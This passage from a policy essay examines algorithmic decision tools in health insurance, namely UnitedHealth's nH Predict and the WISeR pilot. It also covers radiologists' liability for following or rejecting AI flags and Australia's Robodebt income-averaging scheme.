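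UnitedHealth has said it uses the tool only as "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. The same article describes STAT's report on internal documents in which managers set a goal for clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. For a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If the goal applied to the average across an employee's caseload, the employee could give one patient ten extra days only if other patients left a total of about ten days early.

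Suppose a coordinator thinks a patient needs another week. Under the override test from the bail cases, she should compare the harm from each possible mistake. But following a forecast that is too short harms the patient, while departing from the forecast makes the coordinator miss her target. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that staff who missed their targets risked discipline, so to protect herself she will usually follow the forecast unless the case for an exception is overwhelming.

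In practice the forecast has become a rule, even if the manual still calls the tool a guide. It is stricter than an official rule, which would at least list exceptions that a patient could claim.

An outsider could use discharge records to check whether the forecast determines when care ends. If patients' needs differ by days or weeks but payment nearly always stops within hours of the forecast, then it does. If the end dates vary widely around the forecast, staff are probably using their own judgement.

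### The case against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at home and broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other families have been suing in federal court in Minnesota since November 2023. They allege that the tool UnitedHealth used to predict length of care overrode doctors' decisions. They also allege that the company knew the tool's forecasts were unrealistic and set targets to keep employees from departing from them, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025).

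The Senate investigators obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers. These show that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, while its overall refusal rate hardly changed. For skilled nursing facilities the rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed those requests. The figures don't show that nH Predict caused the increase. They also concern requests for admission, whereas Lokken's family complains that payment ended too soon.

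The investigators also found minutes about a different UnitedHealthcare tool, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. In early tests, reviews became faster and denials increased. According to the minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That could be true, since a tool that catches real mistakes would also increase denials.

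UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that nH Predict did not decide whether patients could enter a nursing facility. In notes for a January 2022 presentation, someone had written that a coordinator completes nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement, but the company said any suggestion that it decided admission was an error. UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS all say that only physicians can make a final denial on medical grounds. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the families' main complaint, because a physician can sign every denial and still feel pressure to follow the forecast.

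In February 2025 the court dismissed several of the families' claims but let two continue, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into a contract, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents in six of the seven categories the families had requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. These documents include records of whether the company designed the tool to replace physicians' judgement. The order does not decide the merits of the case, according to HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026).

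In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked for permission to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price set through a regulator. The families replied in their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. Almost three years into the case, the court had not ruled on whether nH Predict deprived anyone of care they were entitled to.

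### What reversed denials can show

Many reports of the lawsuit mention a "90% error rate". This figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed. But the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

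*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026 by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), gives firmer figures. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of those refusals. The insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals, and 97% of those made by naviHealth.

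Out of every 100 refusals, then, about 18 led to an appeal and 17 to a reversal. The number of wrong refusals could be from about 17 to 99. This resembles the selective labels problem in the bail studies, because the insurer looks again only at cases that somebody appeals. People with strong cases, or with a relative who has time to fight, are probably more likely to appeal. At the Senate hearing, the Wisconsin attorney Christine Huberty described an 89-year-old in her own family who went home against medical advice because another appeal seemed too stressful.

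A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable, since the doctor may have sent better records with the appeal. Reversal rates also vary by type of care. Insurers reversed only 43% of appealed refusals for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to the AHA, the hospitals' trade association. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility refusals, as Becker's reported in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Either its first decisions were very poor or it approves care for almost anyone who appeals. In both cases, a patient who accepts the first answer may go without care that an equally sick patient gets by appealing.

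A better method is to check a sample of all denials, whether or not anyone appealed them. HHS OIG did this for 2019 and found that 13% of the denied requests it examined met Medicare's coverage rules, according to the Senate report. That sample covered many kinds of care and many insurers, so the 13% figure is not an error rate for nH Predict. Independent doctors could check a sample of naviHealth's end dates in the same way.

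### Why insurers question doctors at all

The treating doctor can be wrong too, and a nursing facility may earn more by keeping a patient longer. HHS OIG audited one facility, found that nearly all the services it had billed failed to meet Medicare's requirements, and asked it to refund $31.2 million (*Nearly All Skilled Nursing Services Provided by Pinnacle Multicare*). The facility disputes this. A doctor may also recommend a longer stay because she fears a malpractice claim if she sends someone home too early.

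Lisa Grabert, a health policy researcher, told the Senate hearing that insurers need prior authorisation, the requirement that they approve care in advance, because they carry the financial risk. In her view, members accept these checks in return for extra benefits, and weakening the checks would shift costs back to taxpayers. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that a bill to reform the process would cost $16.2 billion over ten years.

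Less care can also be enough. The Senate report cites studies in which Medicare Advantage members used less care after hospital than people in traditional Medicare and did as well or better, for example returning to hospital less often. Most of those studies use data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealthcare's denials increased, but they suggest that some longer stays bring no benefit. If two doctors keep similar patients for very different lengths of time, an insurer has good reason to ask why.

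A forecast could help the insurer choose which stays to review. When a patient stays past the predicted date, a clinician could examine her, ask the therapist about her progress and then decide whether she still needs care. The insurer would still catch needless stays, but it would need a finding about that patient before it stopped paying.

### Laws on medical necessity and AI

Since January 2024, federal rules have allowed a Medicare Advantage insurer to refuse care in a particular setting after a hospital stay only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for it. In a February 2024 memo, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained that under these rules insurers may use AI to help predict a length of stay but must base decisions about medical necessity on "the individual patient's circumstances".

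An insurer that stops paying on day 17 only because the forecast was 16.6 days would break this rule. A breach is much harder to show if a doctor reads the file, sees the forecast and has a target to meet. The Senate investigators complained that CMS had not explained how insurers should keep a forecast from influencing the reviewer. They wanted insurers to disclose how they use predictive tools and to write internal rules against undue influence. CMS had already declined to make insurers report which software they used in a decision, because it thought the work would outweigh the benefit.

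California went further with Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025. A tool that insurers use to judge medical necessity must consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and it may not rely solely on data about a group. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care for reasons of medical necessity. Every forecast rests on data about other people, as the argument over Eric Loomis's sentence showed, so the ban on relying solely on group data makes most sense as a duty to consider the individual patient as well, which an insurer fails to do when it treats an average length of care as a limit.

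Other states followed in 2025. Texas prohibits reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial personally and exercise independent judgement. But federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, so these laws mainly protect people with other kinds of private insurance and probably would not have helped Lokken.

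Even if a clinician must make the decision, her employer can still reward her for agreeing with the software. Regulators could deal with these incentives more directly by forbidding insurers to tie staff pay, promotion or discipline to how closely decisions match a forecast.

### The WISeR pilot

In January 2026 the federal government began testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required advance approval. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, runs in six states until the end of 2031 and covers just over a dozen kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. The government had some reason to look at these services, since average spending each time a patient received a skin substitute rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures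 in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

WISeR leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and excludes emergencies and treatments where delay would be dangerous. The software may not make the final decision to refuse payment, and only a licensed clinician may recommend refusal. According to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026), CMS says it will penalise contractors for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates.

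However, CMS pays the six technology companies that run the reviews a percentage of the savings from denied care. Suppose a company earns $200 by refusing an injection, and about 17 in 100 wrong refusals are discovered, as in the nursing-facility figures. CMS would have to set a penalty of nearly $1,200 for each wrong refusal it discovered to remove the profit from making them. If CMS checked a random sample of refusals itself, it would discover more of the wrong ones, so a smaller penalty would be enough.

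The first results show that patients are getting fewer of these treatments. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, before and after the launch. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%, as HealthDay reported in *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Services that did not need approval showed no significant change, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, so the programme probably caused the fall. The comparison can't separate the effects of the AI and the extra paperwork, since the six states got both at once. Neprash said that nobody can yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

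Some of the care may only have been delayed. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one injection, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. An executive at an Ohio urology practice estimated that requests took two weeks, although the programme proposes 72 hours, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. In Texas, officials estimated that contractors approved 62% of requests on the first try. Doctors can send more information and ask again, so the other 38% were not all final refusals. Within three months of the launch, CMS had asked at least four of the six contractors to explain problems or submit plans to correct them.

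CMS will have to decide whether to extend WISeR to more states and treatments. Lower spending is a poor basis for that decision, because a contractor that refused necessary injections would also save money. CMS could ask independent doctors to review a random sample of refused requests, and check whether those patients later needed stronger painkillers or surgery.

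## Radiology and the doctor's liability for following or rejecting the machine

In the insurance cases, a company's forecast conflicts with the treating doctor's judgement. Doctors also use predictive software themselves, and a patient injured by a wrong diagnosis usually sues the doctor.

Suppose a 50-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with sudden weakness down one side. A clot-dissolving drug may save his speech and movement if a clot is blocking an artery in his brain, but it can make the bleeding much worse if an artery has burst, so he has a CT scan first. Software flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist, the doctor who interprets the images, thinks the bright patch on it is a harmless calcium deposit. The man will get the drug if she reports a normal scan, but not if she reports a bleed.

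### Four outcomes from one scan

To win a negligence case in the United States, a patient has to show that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of a competent doctor in her specialty, and that this failure caused his injury.

| | There is a bleed | There is no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the flag | He rightly goes without the drug. Her reading caused no injury, so he has no claim. | He misses a drug that might have helped. Would a competent radiologist have reported a bleed on these images, and would the drug probably have worked? |
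| She rejects the flag | The drug makes the bleeding worse. Would a competent radiologist have dismissed this patch, knowing that the software had flagged it? | He rightly gets the drug. Her reading caused no injury, so he has no claim. |

The software's mistake does not automatically excuse a radiologist who follows a false flag, because she had the images in front of her. A radiologist who rejects a correct flag is not automatically liable either, since competent radiologists miss some bleeds. But she will find it harder to argue that nobody could have seen the bleed, because the software flagged it before she made the mistake. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as observing that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it themselves, they are reluctant to excuse a specialist who missed it.

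Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, gave the first clear account of how malpractice law would treat a doctor's decision to follow or reject software's advice, mainly advice about treatment. Courts generally protect a doctor who gives standard care, even if the software recommended something that would have worked better. If she departs from standard care on the software's advice and the patient is harmed, she will probably be liable. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits should therefore use the software only to confirm what she would have done anyway. Gerke gave much the same advice in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), though she expects jurors to become more willing to accept a doctor's reliance on AI.

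That advice is less useful to the radiologist. A drug has a standard dose, but "bleed" and "no bleed" are both ordinary readings of a scan, so she can't protect herself by choosing the conventional one. A court would have to consider how carefully she examined the scan.

Courts have rarely had to decide whether a doctor is liable for following or rejecting a machine's advice. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, few of which involved AI. A patient who sues his doctor must show that the doctor acted unreasonably in following the software or departing from it. This is difficult because a program may work well for most patients and badly for some, and the doctor may have no way of knowing which kind of patient she has. If the patient also can't identify a specific design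 defect, his claim against the developer will probably fail, and he may get no compensation for an injury that the software helped to cause.

### How mock jurors judge a doctor who rejects advice

Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but lawyers negotiate with a jury's likely verdict in mind. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, therefore asked American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. Hospital software recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as large. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and in every version his choice harmed the patient. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The analysis covered the 1,356 people who passed the comprehension checks.

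In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults. They also tested 248 German hospital doctors, because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
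| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give the large dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the large dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 experiment, doctors whose dose matched the software's recommendation scored 1.22 points higher than doctors who gave the same dose against its recommendation, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points. So participants cared about standard care, as Price and colleagues expected, but they cared more about whether the doctor's dose matched the software's recommendation. In the 2023 sample, the two effects were smaller, at 0.42 and 0.29 points. This could reflect more cautious attitudes to AI, or just differences between the samples and the wording.

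Rejecting unorthodox advice gives a doctor little protection. In 2020, participants rated a doctor who rejected such advice slightly lower than one who accepted it, and in the later American sample the difference was not statistically significant. Doctors looked most clearly unreasonable when they rejected advice that matched standard care.

The experiments can't separate a dislike of rejecting software from hindsight. The doctor's choice always caused harm, so the software was wrong whenever he accepted its advice and right whenever he rejected it. Participants may have blamed him more for rejecting advice that turned out to be right, whether it came from software or a person. They also heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate with other jurors.

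### Missing what the software found

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested the radiologist's problem more directly in 2025. Participants read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed, in a case much like the one above, or a cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people judged the brain bleed case and 682 the cancer case. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case, and the radiologist made the same mistake in every version. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient.

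| Version | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it, and jurors learned that 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned that 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist, who had missed a bleed, lost the case almost 17 percentage points more often when the software had found it than when no software was involved. When the software had missed it too, she did not do better than with no software by a statistically significant margin.

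Error rates changed this in the bleed case. If half of all flags are false, a radiologist who doubts one is not obviously careless. A low error rate helped her when the software had also missed the bleed, which makes sense because a bleed that such reliable software misses is probably hard to see. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein instead suspects that people assume AI gets everything right, and that any error rate reminds them it doesn't. The effects were much weaker in the cancer case, so a defence lawyer could not rely on them.

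Buying the software could still reduce a hospital's losses in court. A doctor who misses a bleed after rejecting a flag is more likely to lose the case, but far fewer bleeds would be missed. Suppose that radiologists working alone miss 100 bleeds, and that the software would have flagged 80 of them. If the radiologists accept 60 of those flags, they miss only 40 bleeds, 20 of which the software flagged. If every patient sued and juries decided as these participants did, patients would win about 56 cases without the software and 25 with it.

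### When a doctor follows the flag to avoid blame

A radiologist knows that if she rejects the software's flag on a scan and is wrong, a lawyer could show the flag to a jury. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals permanently store the software's findings with the images. It also cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

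Suppose the software flags a spot on a chest scan that the radiologist thinks is an old scar, with a 3% chance of being cancer. Assume that needless follow-up tests do 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer does 20. Under the override test from the bail cases, she should order the follow-up tests if the chance of cancer is above 1/21 (just under 5%), so she should leave this spot alone. But if fear of a lawsuit makes a missed cancer seem three times as bad to her, her threshold falls to 1/61 (below 2%), and she orders the tests. For every 100 patients like this one, the tests would prevent 60 units of harm and cause 97.

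Baird describes this pressure in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests, he says, and everybody shares the cost. For the man with the stroke, following the flag is also risky, because he may lose a drug that could have prevented permanent disability. The juror experiments measured blame rather than doctors' responses to it, so they don't show how often radiologists give in to this pressure.

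Reading a scan both before and after seeing the software's result can reduce the blame on a radiologist. In a second experiment, 282 participants read about a radiologist who rejected a correct flag for a brain bleed. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 74.7% sided with the patient when she had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 52.9% when she had read it both before and after. The first reading shows that she formed her own opinion, as a judge would by setting a provisional sentence before opening a risk report. The experiment doesn't show whether the order or the extra reading made the difference. It also tested only a correct flag. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when she and the software both miss something.

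### Whether radiologists read better with AI

Evidence from earlier systems is mixed on whether doctors do better when they take the software's output into account, though jurors who blame a radiologist for rejecting a flag may assume that they do. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists chest X-rays to assess, with or without a model's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the predictions did not on average, even though the model alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

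Predictions helped when the model was confident and did harm when it was unsure, a difference the average did not show. Radiologists also gave the model's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, and treated the two as independent. If a radiologist and the model both identify pneumonia from the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests would be. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either the model or a radiologist, and only rarely to both.

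Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found something similar across many tasks in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. Compared with that better performer, combinations tended to do better when the human was stronger and worse when the AI was. They typically did worse on tasks where people chose between given options, as a radiologist does when deciding whether a scan is normal. These experiments also predate the systems of 2025 and 2026, so they are better evidence of how people use advice than of how good the advice is now.

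Larger and more recent studies of breast screening are more encouraging. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a system in which software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. In that system, one radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the system found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work and almost no increase in false alarms. Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in 2026 that no more cancers came to light between screenings than under the usual method.

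*Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection in Population-Based Mammography Screening* (Nora Eisemann and colleagues, 2025), a German study of 463,094 women, looked at disagreements like the one over the stroke patient's scan. When a radiologist called a mammogram normal and the software rated it highly suspicious, she got a warning to look again. This happened in about 1.5% of the scans read with AI, or nearly 4,000. The warnings led to further tests for 541 women, 204 of whom had cancer.

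So about one warning in 19 led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists overrode most of the warnings, and more than a third of the women who were tested because of a warning had cancer. That suggests radiologists were good at picking out the warnings worth following up. But most women whose warnings were dismissed had no further tests at the time, so we can't tell from the study how many of those overrides were mistakes. The study also wasn't randomised, since radiologists chose when to use the software.

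Neither breast-screening study let software make the final decision alone. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a 2026 review, describes a large study of chest X-rays in which evaluators accepted 70.5% of reports that AI wrote by itself and 73.3% of those by radiologists. The AI reports had slightly more false alarms and missed findings.

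In a 2025 trial outside radiology, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those with ordinary reference sources. The model alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it. The trial therefore supports giving doctors the model but provides no evidence that they improved on its answers.

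Checking the software also takes time. In *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a small 2026 study of software with many false alarms, radiologists worked more slowly with the software, seemingly because they double-checked its suggestions on top of their usual reading. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* found that AI could replace one of two human readers of eye photographs, with comparable accuracy in some settings and much less human work. In that study, the AI read the photographs independently and a human settled the disagreements. These results suggest that a hospital's choice of who reads what, and in which order, may matter as much as whether it buys the software.

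### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the title phrase for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The phrase comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One example is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A light in the control room suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and the operators took much of the blame for acting on what they saw. Blaming the nearest human protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

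In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a 2023 case that Mello and Guha describe, doctors used a program to screen a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects. The program wrongly classified the patient's results as normal, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial, on the allegation that they should have checked the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the software licence left final decisions to the doctors. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* treats such licence terms as a useful defence for developers. A developer can thus use a contract to put doctors in the crumple zone in advance, leaving them exposed to liability for the program's errors.

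The radiologist who rejects a correct flag fits less well. She could see the images, had the authority to report a bleed, and made the error herself. Jurors judged her more harshly because of the software's flag, but they were not blaming her for a software failure. The chemotherapy experiments point the other way, since participants were fairly lenient towards a doctor who followed bad advice from the software, and some of the blame shifted from the doctor to the software.

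The radiologist's control also depends on other people's decisions. If a hospital expects her to read a scan every few minutes, shows her the flag first and never tells her how often flags are false, she has the final say but little chance to use it well. Elish's idea draws attention to those decisions, but it leaves open how much control a person needs before it is fair to blame her, and a careless radiologist could use it as an excuse. It also concerns blame more than money, since a doctor's insurer or employer often pays the damages. The Robodebt case raises a philosophical argument about nearly the opposite problem, that nobody may be responsible for a machine's decision.

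### Moving liability away from the doctor

Medical Economics (2025) reports Gerke's view that physicians and hospitals currently bear the liability. In focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, her team found that most accepted final responsibility even when they used AI. Radiologists seem less sure. In a European survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm from AI, while another 41% preferred to share responsibility with the manufacturer.

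Hospitals already pay for the negligence of doctors they employ, but many American hospital doctors are independent contractors. A broader rule could make the hospital liable for any negligent reading on its premises, and for choosing or monitoring software badly. This would put the cost on the hospital, which buys the software, sets the workload and can compare thousands of flags with patients' outcomes. A radiologist would have less personal reason to follow a flag she doubted. But a hospital that feared liability for rejected flags could order its staff to follow all of them. It would have less reason to do so if it also had to pay for harm from false alarms, but patients rarely sue over a needless test.

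Making developers pay for wrong output would give them a reason to improve their software and publish its error rates. American courts have often treated medical software as a service rather than a product, which makes strict product liability (liability without proof of carelessness) hard to apply. Federal law also shields makers of devices that have passed the strictest government approval process, though most AI devices have come through an easier one. A new European Union directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it from December 2026.

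Developer liability could increase the pressure on doctors to agree with the machine. If the company pays when a doctor follows a wrong flag, but the doctor pays when she wrongly rejects one, she is safer if she always follows. The company has a similar reason to flag too much if a missed cancer brings a lawsuit and a false alarm doesn't. To avoid this, the law would have to protect a doctor who rejects a flag for good reasons, even if she turns out to be wrong.

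Patients who sue a developer also need evidence of what went wrong inside the system. Two American patients who had strokes after sinus surgery have sued over TruDi, a surgical navigation system to which Acclarent had added AI. Acclarent denies the claims, and its owner says there is no evidence that the AI caused the injuries. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Medical AI Reaches the Court* (2026), a Texas appeals court in September 2026 rejected Acclarent's petition in a dispute over redacted documents. Access to such documents may determine whether a patient can identify a defect, though the ruling doesn't decide who was at fault.

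Hospitals and developers can also divide liability by contract. Mello and Guha recommend that developers pay for errors in the software's output, and hospitals for poor installation or misuse. They think hospitals can get such terms because many developers are competing for their business. Digital Diagnostics, whose software detects eye disease in people with diabetes without a doctor interpreting the images, has accepted liability for injuries that its system causes. That seems sensible, since no doctor is there to override the result. A contract for software that only advises is harder to write, because the two sides may dispute whether an injury came from the software's output or from the radiologist's response to it.

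Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021) also consider insurance and special no-fault systems, in which a fund compensates injured patients whether or not anyone was careless. A radiologist would then face the same financial consequences whether she followed the flag or rejected it, so she could concentrate on whether it was likely to be right. But nobody would have to pay more for bad software or rushed readings unless the fund charged for them. The fund could base each hospital's contribution on its record, using random checks of both followed and rejected flags, so that hospitals would pay more for needless tests as well as for missed cancers.

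## Robodebt, where a formula ran as a rule and responsibility was hard to place

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used an automated calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. A computer system compared their tax records with the earnings they had declared while on benefits and estimated what they owed. If they couldn't disprove the estimate, the government began to collect. In many cases no official had checked the calculation, so responsibility was harder to place than for a misread scan, where the patient can name the doctor who read it.

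The calculation was simple division, with no machine learning and no forecast of anyone's behaviour. Robodebt still belongs among these cases because the government replaced a fact about a person with a statistical estimate and used that estimate to decide the person's case. It also tests a claim some philosophers have made about much more sophisticated machines, that nobody may be responsible for the harm they cause.

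### How averaging created a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients declare their earnings, and the government reduces their payments if they earn above a certain amount. The tax office usually has only a total from each employer, for a period of up to a year. If the two records didn't match and the person gave no acceptable explanation, the system spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period, according to an overview by the Royal Commission into the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

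Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits, earning nothing. She declares this correctly. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | While she worked | While she was on benefits |
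|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging shows | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | No claim | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850. The government could add a 10% penalty and demand A$6,435 from someone who owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount in every fortnight of the period, but many people on benefits have incomes that vary. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme's data for the Royal Commission, uses students as an example. Australia's tax year runs from July to June, while the academic year roughly follows the calendar. A student who finishes in December and starts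 a job in January has six months of benefits and six months of wages in one tax year. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Whiteford warned about the problem in 2017 and could hardly believe the government was doing this.

The insurers who stopped paying for nursing care on the day an average patient's care would end made a similar mistake. But they at least had to estimate, since nobody knows in advance how long a patient will need care. By contrast, this woman's payslips would have shown what she earned in a past fortnight.

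### Twenty thousand letters a week

The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had compared its records with the tax office's for years. It used to treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. By late 2016 the new system was sending 20,000 notices a week.

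| | Earlier reviews | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| First response to a mismatch | An officer checked the file and contacted the person | A letter told the person to explain it online |
| Who had to find the pay records | The officer, who could require employers to supply them | The person |
| Use of averaging | Limited, and often with the person's agreement | Automatic, if the person supplied nothing better |
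| Period covered | One year at a time | Several years, going back about five |

The burden of proof had shifted from officers to recipients, who now needed evidence that they did not owe a debt. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months, but the letters asked about earnings from up to five years earlier. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. The staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would have to respond online.

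Many people never saw a letter because the department sent letters to old addresses and to online accounts they no longer checked. In trials during 2015, only about 40% of people got in touch. Others logged on and correctly confirmed the annual figure, but were not warned that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

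The averaged figure was formally a default. Staff could change the default in the child-protection and insurance cases, but under Robodebt that task fell mainly to the person who stood to lose from it. If she didn't know about the default, it took effect automatically.

The government expected large savings because it had found 866,857 mismatches in three years of records. But a mismatch is not necessarily an overpayment, and staff had already reviewed the most promising files, which the Royal Commission thought had probably yielded most of the money. Staff had picked those files for their large debts, so the returns were a poor guide to what the remaining files would yield.

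### Why the method had no legal basis

The Social Security Act based each payment on a recipient's actual fortnightly income, and nothing in it allowed the government to use an average instead. A government needs evidence to claim a debt, and a recipient's failure to answer a letter wasn't evidence of what she had earned in any fortnight. The 10% penalty had even less support, because it required proof that she had failed to report a change in her income.

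Government lawyers had identified the main problem before the scheme began:

- Late 2014: in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the Act.
- February 2015: a briefing told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, agreed to develop it.
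- March 2015: the proposal prepared for Cabinet left out any mention of averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. Cabinet approved the scheme.
- August 2018: the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Officials never had the draft finalised, although, as Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* notes, the department's legal team paid the invoice.
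- September 2019: the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income.

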